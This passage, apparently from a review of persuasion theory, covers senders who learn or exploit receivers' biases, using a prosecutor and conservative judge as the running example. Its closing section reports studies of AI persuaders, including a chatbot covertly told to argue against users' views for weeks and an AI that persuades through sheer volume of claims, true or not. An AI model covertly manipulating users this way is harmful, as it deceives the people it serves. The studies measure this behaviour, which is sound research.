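| 1/2 | 0.79 | Acquits | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| 1/4 | 0.54 | Acquits | 0.29 to 0.54 |
| 1/16 | 0.35, 0.41, 0.47, 0.54 | Convicts three times, then acquits | 0.47 to 0.54 |
| 1/256 | Seven values from 0.477 to 0.501 | Convicts six times, then acquits | 0.497 to 0.501 |

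The sender needs about 31 cases on average to make these 13 "guilty" reports, and only four of the reports don't lead to a conviction. Six tests at the middle of the range would take fewer cases, but the algorithm is designed to keep losses small over a long series, where the time it takes hardly matters.

Pan and colleagues measure the loss as regret, the number of convictions the prosecutor can expect to lose over T cases compared with someone who knew α from the start. They prove that the algorithm's regret grows no faster than log log T, up to a constant factor that depends on the problem. In base 2, log log T is about 3.3 for a thousand cases, 4.3 for a million and 5.3 for a trillion. Their guarantee for testing the middle of the range is of order log T, which is about 10, 20 and 40 for the same numbers of cases.

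Regret grows so slowly because he squares the step size. When the range is 1/16 wide and the step is 1/256, he may need up to 16 successful reports to cross it, but each uses an α within 1/16 of the right one and so loses him little. The total loss from crossing a range therefore stays below a fixed number of convictions, however narrow the range is. Each crossing roughly squares the range's width, so squaring the number of cases adds only one crossing. Pan and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee regret of a lower order.

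With more states and actions, the evidence needed for each action changes with α, so there is no single threshold to search for. The general algorithm first uses Chen and colleagues' tests to narrow the range of α. It then takes schemes that would work for every α still in the range and adjusts them slightly to test the range's edges. The regret is again of order log log T.

The conservative judge remains protected when the prosecutor learns her bias. While he is testing her, she convicts only on reports that make guilt at least 70% likely. Once he has learned her α, she gets 87% of verdicts right, as she would have if he had known it all along. In the three-action problem, however, the payoff of the receiver with α = 1/3 falls from 0.30 to 0.25 if a sender who took her for a Bayesian learns her bias.

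### What could mislead the learner

The algorithm assumes that α never changes. By the end, the prosecutor has stopped testing and his reports are only just strong enough to persuade the judge. If her α then slips from 0.50 to 0.49, her target posterior rises from 0.70 to 0.708 and he loses every case from then on. If he aimed for 0.75 instead, he would win 40 cases in a hundred rather than 43, but his reports would still work if α fell to about 0.44. Pan and colleagues let the prior and the payoffs vary from case to case, but α has to stay the same. That assumption is doubtful if people under-react more as evidence accumulates, as Benjamin's review found.

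It also assumes that her decisions always match her α. Suppose the judge with α = 0.5 acquits by mistake when he tests 0.35. He concludes that her α is below 0.35 and never reconsiders. From then on he makes guilt at least 87% likely, and she is right about 96% of the time. If she instead convicts by mistake when he tests 0.54, he settles on evidence that is too weak, and she acquits everyone. Pan and colleagues leave noisy behaviour as an open problem.

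Other work assumes the sender knows less about the receiver. In *Online Bayesian Persuasion Without a Clue* (2024), the sender doesn't know the receiver's payoffs and has to learn how she responds. In *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (2026), the receiver also gets information from outside sources that the sender can neither see nor control, and he learns about it only from her actions. This makes bias harder to measure, because a judge who ignores a strong report may be conservative, or she may have heard something that contradicts it.

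A receiver might also mislead the sender on purpose. Pan and colleagues rule this out by assuming that she always takes the action that looks best in the current round, without considering what he will learn from it. Without this assumption, their algorithm would be easy to exploit. Suppose a Bayesian judge expects 10,000 cases and knows that the prosecutor will follow the algorithm. She acquits after each of his first five "guilty" reports, however strong they are. He concludes that her α is barely above 2/7 and discloses practically everything from then on.

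The pretence lasts about 14 cases on average. During it she is right 70% of the time, the same as she would be against a prosecutor who knew she was Bayesian. Afterwards she gets almost every verdict right. The pretence does require her to acquit people she knows are almost certainly guilty, since the fifth report is close to conclusive proof.

A prosecutor who suspected the judge of acquitting to mislead him would stop treating her acquittals as reliable evidence of her bias. He might keep sending weak reports until she gave in, and the outcome would then depend on which of them was more patient. The assumption that she doesn't mislead him is safer when he meets each receiver only once, because she can't benefit later from misleading him. But then he can learn only how biases are distributed among receivers, so he again has to design one scheme for many judges.

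A receiver who learns from experience isn't necessarily safer either. Chen and Lin also study a receiver who uses a standard learning algorithm to work out how to respond to the sender's messages. The sender can always do almost as well against her as against a receiver who responds perfectly from the start, and in one of their examples he does much better.

### Fitting schemes to real people

Tang and Ho (2021), in *On the Bayesian Rational Assumption in Information Design*, studied how people respond to different schemes and what a sender should do in response. They recruited 400 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each worker answered 20 questions. In each question, a computer picked one of two urns and drew a ball from it. The worker knew how likely each urn was to be picked and how many red and blue balls each contained. After seeing the ball's colour,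 she guessed which urn it came from and earned 3 cents if she was right.

Urn X had a prior probability of 0.4 for about half the workers and 0.2 for the rest. Tang and Ho chose the contents of the urns so that the correct probability of X after a red ball ranged from 0.2 to 0.9 in both groups. Bayesians in either group would have switched from guessing Y to guessing X at 0.5. The workers' guesses differed between the groups even when the correct probability was the same, and the share who chose X rose gradually rather than jumping at 0.5.

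Tang and Ho fitted a model in which some workers guess and the rest distort the Bayesian posterior and choose with some randomness. They compared it with a model that had the same share of guessers but assumed that everyone else was Bayesian. On data not used for fitting, their model's prediction error was 0.042 in the group with the higher prior and 0.051 in the other. The Bayesian model's error was 0.123 in both groups.

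They then calculated how often each scheme would have led workers to choose X, the sender's preferred choice. With the higher prior, the best scheme made X between 60% and 70% likely after a red ball, instead of the 50% that is best against Bayesians. The results for the lower prior were similar. A sender who studied these people would therefore have given them stronger evidence than the standard theory recommends.

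This doesn't show that the workers were conservative, because random choice alone can have the same effect. Suppose the judge updates perfectly but chooses with the kind of randomness in Tang and Ho's model, convicting 73% of the time when guilt is 60% likely. The prosecutor's best "guilty" report then makes guilt about 68% likely, because stronger evidence makes her more likely to convict. She ends up right about 83% of the time, because the better evidence prevents more wrong verdicts than her randomness causes.

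Tang and Ho acknowledge that an abstract urn task may not reflect how people respond to, say, a seller's product information. They also tried only one way of presenting each scheme, and their fitted model describes a group of workers rather than any individual.

A sender might instead practise on simulated receivers. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) had language models play judges in real historical trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. They gave the models formulas for updating beliefs, including Bayes' rule, conservatism and Grether's rule. Large models could follow the formulas from instructions alone; small models could not, but extra training reduced their errors by 26.5% on unseen versions of the formulas.

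Cheng and colleagues then trained small models as persuaders. Those that practised on a variety of simulated judges changed beliefs by 2.5% to 12% more on average than those that practised only on Bayesian ones, even when the target was OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, which was not told to follow a particular formula. A sender may therefore gain from preparing for many biases without first finding out which one he faces. But the targets were other models, and the score measures only how far their beliefs moved. A prosecutor can move a conservative judge further with better evidence or more skilful argument, but only better evidence would make her verdicts more accurate.

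## Undoing a known bias through repetition, timing and other means

A prosecutor who knows that the judge under-reacts to evidence may be able to persuade her without giving her stronger evidence. He could split his case into several reports, dwell on the ones that suit him, or choose when to send them. These tactics can help against a biased judge, depending on how she applies her bias to each successive message. They would not help against a Bayesian judge, because some single message would leave her with the same range of beliefs as any given sequence of messages.

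### Several messages instead of one

Azrieli and Das study a receiver who applies her bias afresh to every message. Her belief after one message becomes her prior for the next, and each time she moves only part of the way from that prior to the Bayesian posterior. When the prosecutor proves guilt, the belief of the judge with α = 0.5 rises from 0.30 to 0.65. If he proves it again, her belief rises to 0.825, and with enough repetition she approaches certainty. Azrieli and Das call this "eventual learning", meaning that if the sender keeps presenting information that points to a particular posterior, the receiver's belief converges to it.

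Because the conservative judge never rules anything out, the prosecutor also gets a second chance. After an "innocent" report, a Bayesian judge is certain of innocence and the case is over, but the conservative judge still thinks guilt is 15% likely. Although the prosecutor knows the defendant is innocent, he can order further tests that occasionally give a false positive, and a strong enough false positive will make the judge convict.

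Azrieli and Das show that the prosecutor gains from a sequence, but they do not look for the best one, which they describe as a difficult problem even in simple settings. The judge's case is small enough to work out. With two reports, the prosecutor does best as follows:

- All 30 guilty defendants and 27% of the 70 innocent ones get a first "guilty" report, which raises her belief to 0.46.
- A second report incriminates all of the guilty defendants and 71% of the innocent ones still under suspicion. This brings her belief to 0.50, and she convicts.
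- Of the 51 innocent defendants whom the first report cleared, 3% then get a false positive strong enough to take her from 0.15 to 0.50.

She convicts 15 innocent people in every hundred cases, compared with 13 after the best single report. Most of the increase comes from defendants the first report cleared.

Each of these reports contains new evidence. Reading the same inconclusive report again would not change this judge's belief, because she knows that the second reading would follow the first whether or not the defendant was guilty. A less careful judge might move halfway from her current belief to the correct posterior every time she hears the report. Azrieli and Das do not study such a judge, but she is much easier to persuade through repetition. The table gives correct verdicts per hundred cases for both judges, with α = 0.5.

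| Messages per case | Fresh evidence each time | Same report reread |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.1 | 87.1 |
| 2 | 85.0 | 77.1 |
| 3 | 83.6 | 73.2 |
| No limit | 79.5 | 70.0 |

Rereading eventually eliminates the second judge's entire gain from her conservatism, but the first judge keeps more than half of her gain however many reports she sees.

Neither judge ever convicts more than 60% of defendants, the most a Bayesian would. The belief of the judge who hears the same report again always lies between her prior and the correct posterior, so it can reach 0.50 only if the correct posterior is at least 0.50. At least half of the people she convicts must therefore be guilty. The judge who sees fresh evidence starts at odds of guilt of 3 to 7 and convicts at even odds. When the defendant is innocent, no test can raise a Bayesian's odds on average, and the conservative judge's partial response can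 only lower her average. At most 3/7 of innocent defendants can therefore reach even odds, which is 30 of the 70. Azrieli and Das use a similar argument to show that a sender typically can't get everything he wants from a conservative receiver, however long he continues, whereas he can lead a receiver who neglects correlation to believe almost anything.

### When repetition helps the receiver

A judge with α = 0.2 acquits everyone if she gets only one message, because even proof of guilt raises her belief only from 0.30 to 0.44. A second proof raises it to 0.55, and she convicts. Two messages therefore give the prosecutor a reason to inform her, and he has so little room for false reports that she gets more than 99% of verdicts right, compared with 70% with one message. Even with no limit on messages, she is right about 95% of the time. The sudden drop in accuracy for very stubborn judges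 depends on the prosecutor being able to send only one message.

A sender can also gain from a sequence of messages when he and the receiver want the same thing. Azrieli and Das prove that he does whenever a single message can't get the receiver the payoff that a fully informed Bayesian would have. He can repeat the truth until she accepts it. A doctor who tells a reluctant patient the same test result at three appointments overcomes the same bias as the prosecutor does, but to the patient's benefit.

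Azrieli and Das find exactly when a sequence of messages helps a sender who, like the prosecutor, wants one of two actions whatever the state. They assume that the receiver never rules out a state and eventually learns. The sender then gains from a sequence in every such problem if and only if no single scheme can shift all of the receiver's possible beliefs to the same side of her prior. Conservatism satisfies this condition. If a bias violates it, there is some problem in which one message already persuades her every time, so a second adds nothing.

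### Repeating only the good news

Some senders, such as a politician who wants a bureaucrat to work hard on a project, benefit from every increase in the receiver's belief, not only from pushing it past a threshold. If the bureaucrat is conservative, the politician can raise his belief on average by sending a sequence of messages, stopping after bad news and continuing after good news. No single message could do this when the two share a prior.

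Suppose the project has a 30% chance of being worthwhile and the bureaucrat has α = 0.5. The politician runs a trial that reveals whether the project is worthwhile. If it is worthless, the politician says so once and the bureaucrat's belief falls to 0.15. If it is worthwhile, the politician proves it repeatedly until the bureaucrat is nearly certain. The average belief is then 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.15 = 0.405, compared with the prior of 0.30. Proving it only twice would raise the average to about 0.35.

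Azrieli and Das use an example with a prior of 0.50, where unlimited good news raises the average to 0.625. A slightly more elaborate sequence raises it to 0.635, and no sequence can raise it above 0.75. They prove that the sender gains in every problem of this kind, for a class of biases that includes conservatism.

The bureaucrat ends up too optimistic on average, but he is better informed than he was, because the politician has told him the truth about every project and has only chosen how often to repeat it. If the bureaucrat's loss is the squared gap between his belief and the truth, his average loss is 0.21 with no trial, about 0.053 with a single proof, and about 0.016 with repetition. Selective repetition leaves him worse off only in comparison with a sender who also repeats the bad news.

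The order of evidence matters too. A conservative receiver with α = 0.5 who thinks a state is 50% likely, and then sees two equally strong pieces of evidence that point in opposite directions, ends up leaning slightly towards whichever she saw last, whereas a Bayesian would return to 50%. A sender would therefore save his best evidence for the end.

### Biases that sequencing does not weaken

All these effects depend on the receiver discounting each message separately. Azrieli and Das also consider a receiver who updates correctly as the messages arrive and applies her bias only once, at the end. The sender then gains nothing from sending a sequence, so a conservative judge who waits for the whole file and discounts it once keeps her 87% accuracy. In another version, the receiver's belief moves back towards her original prior after every message, and repetition never fully convinces her.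 It is unclear which version fits people best. Azrieli and Das cite a 2025 experiment by Sarnoff in which many participants' next belief depended on more than their last belief and the new evidence.

Kobayashi (2026), in *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, identifies the updating rules under which timing makes no difference. A rule is divisible if the receiver reaches the same belief whether she takes in two pieces of evidence together or one after the other. Kobayashi proves that, under some regularity conditions, the sender gets the same value from one message as from two in every persuasion problem if and only if the receiver's rule is divisible. The main condition is that proof leaves the receiver with the same belief whatever she thought before. Linear conservatism violates this condition, but a second theorem covers rules like it and implies that in some problem the sender strictly prefers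 a sequence of messages.

Bayes' rule is divisible, and so is Grether's rule when the receiver gives her prior its full weight and distorts only the evidence. Suppose she takes the square root of every likelihood ratio. Two reports that should multiply her odds by 4 and by 9 then multiply them by 2 and by 3. Together the reports should multiply her odds by 36, but she multiplies them by 6 whether she gets the reports together or one at a time. The prosecutor therefore can't get around this kind of under-reaction by splitting his evidence.

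Sending more messages doesn't help the prosecutor overcome a judge's pessimism either. She updates by Bayes' rule, so her odds stay at a fixed fraction of the correct odds however many messages she receives. Doubt about the prosecutor's promise protects her less reliably. If she thinks there is a 20% chance that he is a cheat who would fake every report in the case, extra reports do not reassure her. But if she thinks each report separately has a 20% chance of being fake, he can present many weak reports instead of a strong one, and she will discount the whole set less than she would the strong report.

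Base-rate neglect, or giving too little weight to what one believed before, makes the judge far more vulnerable. Suppose she weighs the evidence correctly but raises her prior odds to the power 1/2 each time she updates. With one message, the prosecutor's best scheme leaves her right only 54% of the time. If he first sends a message with no content, her belief in guilt rises from 0.30 to 0.40, and her accuracy falls to 43%. Kobayashi shows that enough empty messages let him win nearly every case, whatever her prior. Kobayashi considers this outcome unnatural, and it may be a reason to doubt that people apply such a rule to every message. Still, Geng and Guan's participants gave their earlier beliefs less than half the proper weight, so the error itself is plausible.

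The table compares the judge's accuracy after the best single message with her accuracy when the prosecutor can send as many as he likes.

| Judge's error | One message | No limit |
|---|---|---|
| Linear conservatism, α = 0.5, applied to each message | 87.1 | 79.5 |
| The same, applied once to the whole file | 87.1 | 87.1 |
| Likelihood ratio to the power 1/2 | 87.1 | 87.1 |
| Pessimistic prior of 0.20 | 82.5 | 82.5 |
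| 20% doubt about the prosecutor | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| 20% doubt about each report | 80.0 | 75.7 |
| Prior odds to the power 1/2 | 54.2 | 30.0 |

Judges whose errors look identical after one message can therefore differ widely after several. A prosecutor who has measured only the point at which a judge stops convicting does not know whether sending several messages would help him.

### Volume and repetition in AI persuasion

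Experiments with AI persuaders give some idea of how volume and repetition affect real people. They measure how far opinions move, but they do not test the theoretical models, because none of the persuaders commits to a signaling scheme and a policy question has no correct posterior against which to judge a change of mind.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated a British policy position on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, world championship debaters and professional canvassers. In the first two experiments, AI moved attitudes by 13.9 points relative to a neutral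 conversation. The debaters' effect was 6.0 points smaller than the AI's, and still 4.1 points smaller after they had practised against the AI. The canvassers, who had a median of about 10,000 conversations behind them, had an effect 5.9 points smaller than the AI's.

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote nearly 300 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. These limits cut the checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12, and across all the groups, the number of claims correlated closely with how much people changed their views. They can't say whether each claim adds a little, whether more claims raise the chance of including one that persuades the person, or whether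 people treat a long list as a sign of a strong case.

The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and the share of false claims was almost unrelated to people's sense that the persuader had lied. This is a problem for the idea that biases protect a receiver, which relies on the persuader having to offer better evidence. If an audience responds to more claims whether or not they are true, a persuader who meets resistance can add claims instead of improving them.

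Initial disagreement did not protect people from the AI either. Among those who began opposed to the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7. Both effects had faded by the time Hackenburg and colleagues offered a new bonus four and a half months later. Among people who answered again after 5 to 10 months, the AI's effect on attitudes had also fallen, from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

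Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot could shift opinions gradually over weeks of ordinary use, rather than in one long conversation. They built an assistant with the usual features, and 3,160 American voters used the normal version for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some participants had a version that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The others kept the normal version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

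| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude, standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment, percentage points | 1 | 21 |

The hidden effect on the attitude scale was barely distinguishable from zero, and the one-point shift in support was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect was growing.

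The chatbot's main obstacle was finding openings to raise basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the participants it was meant to persuade never saw basic income mentioned, even after Velez and colleagues added economic news and suggested topics to the home page. Lack of exposure does not fully explain the small effect, though. Adjusting for the people the chatbot never reached only doubles the estimate, to 0.068. The third of participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings got 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but their views moved no further. The mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what sustained repetition of strong evidence would do.

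The experiment does point to a drawback of repetition that the models leave out. Participants with the persuasive version were slightly more likely to find the assistant biased and to think it was trying to persuade them, and they were less willing to keep using it. Unlike a judge, who has to hear the prosecutor out, a user who notices the pressure can leave. A company could argue more often or more forcefully, but that would make the effort easier to detect. Velez and colleagues also note that they deliberately kept their instructions restrained and did not train the model to persuade, so a determined company might achieve more.

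### Whether people resist AI advice

People who under-weight what an AI system tells them have the kind of bias that could lead a strategic advisor to provide better evidence. The 227 radiologists in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues under-weighted the AI's predictions, although the AI was more accurate than 78% of them. The predictions improved their diagnoses when the AI was confident and worsened them when it was uncertain. In the model that Agarwal and colleagues fit to these results, under-weighting alone could not have done this harm, much as linear conservatism can't leave the judge worse off than if the advisor had said nothing. The harm came from the radiologists' other mistake, which was to overlook that they and the AI were relying on the same X-ray. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration (2026)* builds this mistake into a general model of people who work with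 AI.

People can under-react to advice without distrusting it. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, had online participants judge whether statements were true or false with the help of AI predictions. Participants would have been more accurate if they had followed the AI when it was confident. Almost all of their under-reaction came from overconfidence in their own judgment, while their response to the AI's prediction was about right. Someone who makes this error is hard to persuade when she disagrees with the advisor, and becomes too sure when they agree. An advisor who wanted to exploit her could save his stronger evidence for the cases where she disagrees.

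People can also trust an advisor more without being more likely to act on its advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a donation with a chatbot, discussed it with another person, or had no discussion before deciding. They rated the chatbot as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisor, and also as more sycophantic. Donations did not differ between the three groups. The AI that raised donations so much in Hackenburg and colleagues' study was explicitly instructed to persuade, which may explain why the two studies had different results.

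Resistance also changes with experience. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists and more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI tool for detecting blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. Some overruled half of the tool's positive findings, while others accepted nearly all of them. An advisor who designed his evidence for the average radiologist in the first year would have found most of them easier to convince a year later. Patient mortality did not change. The falling rejection rate alone can't show whether the radiologists had learned when to trust the tool or had become less careful about checking it.
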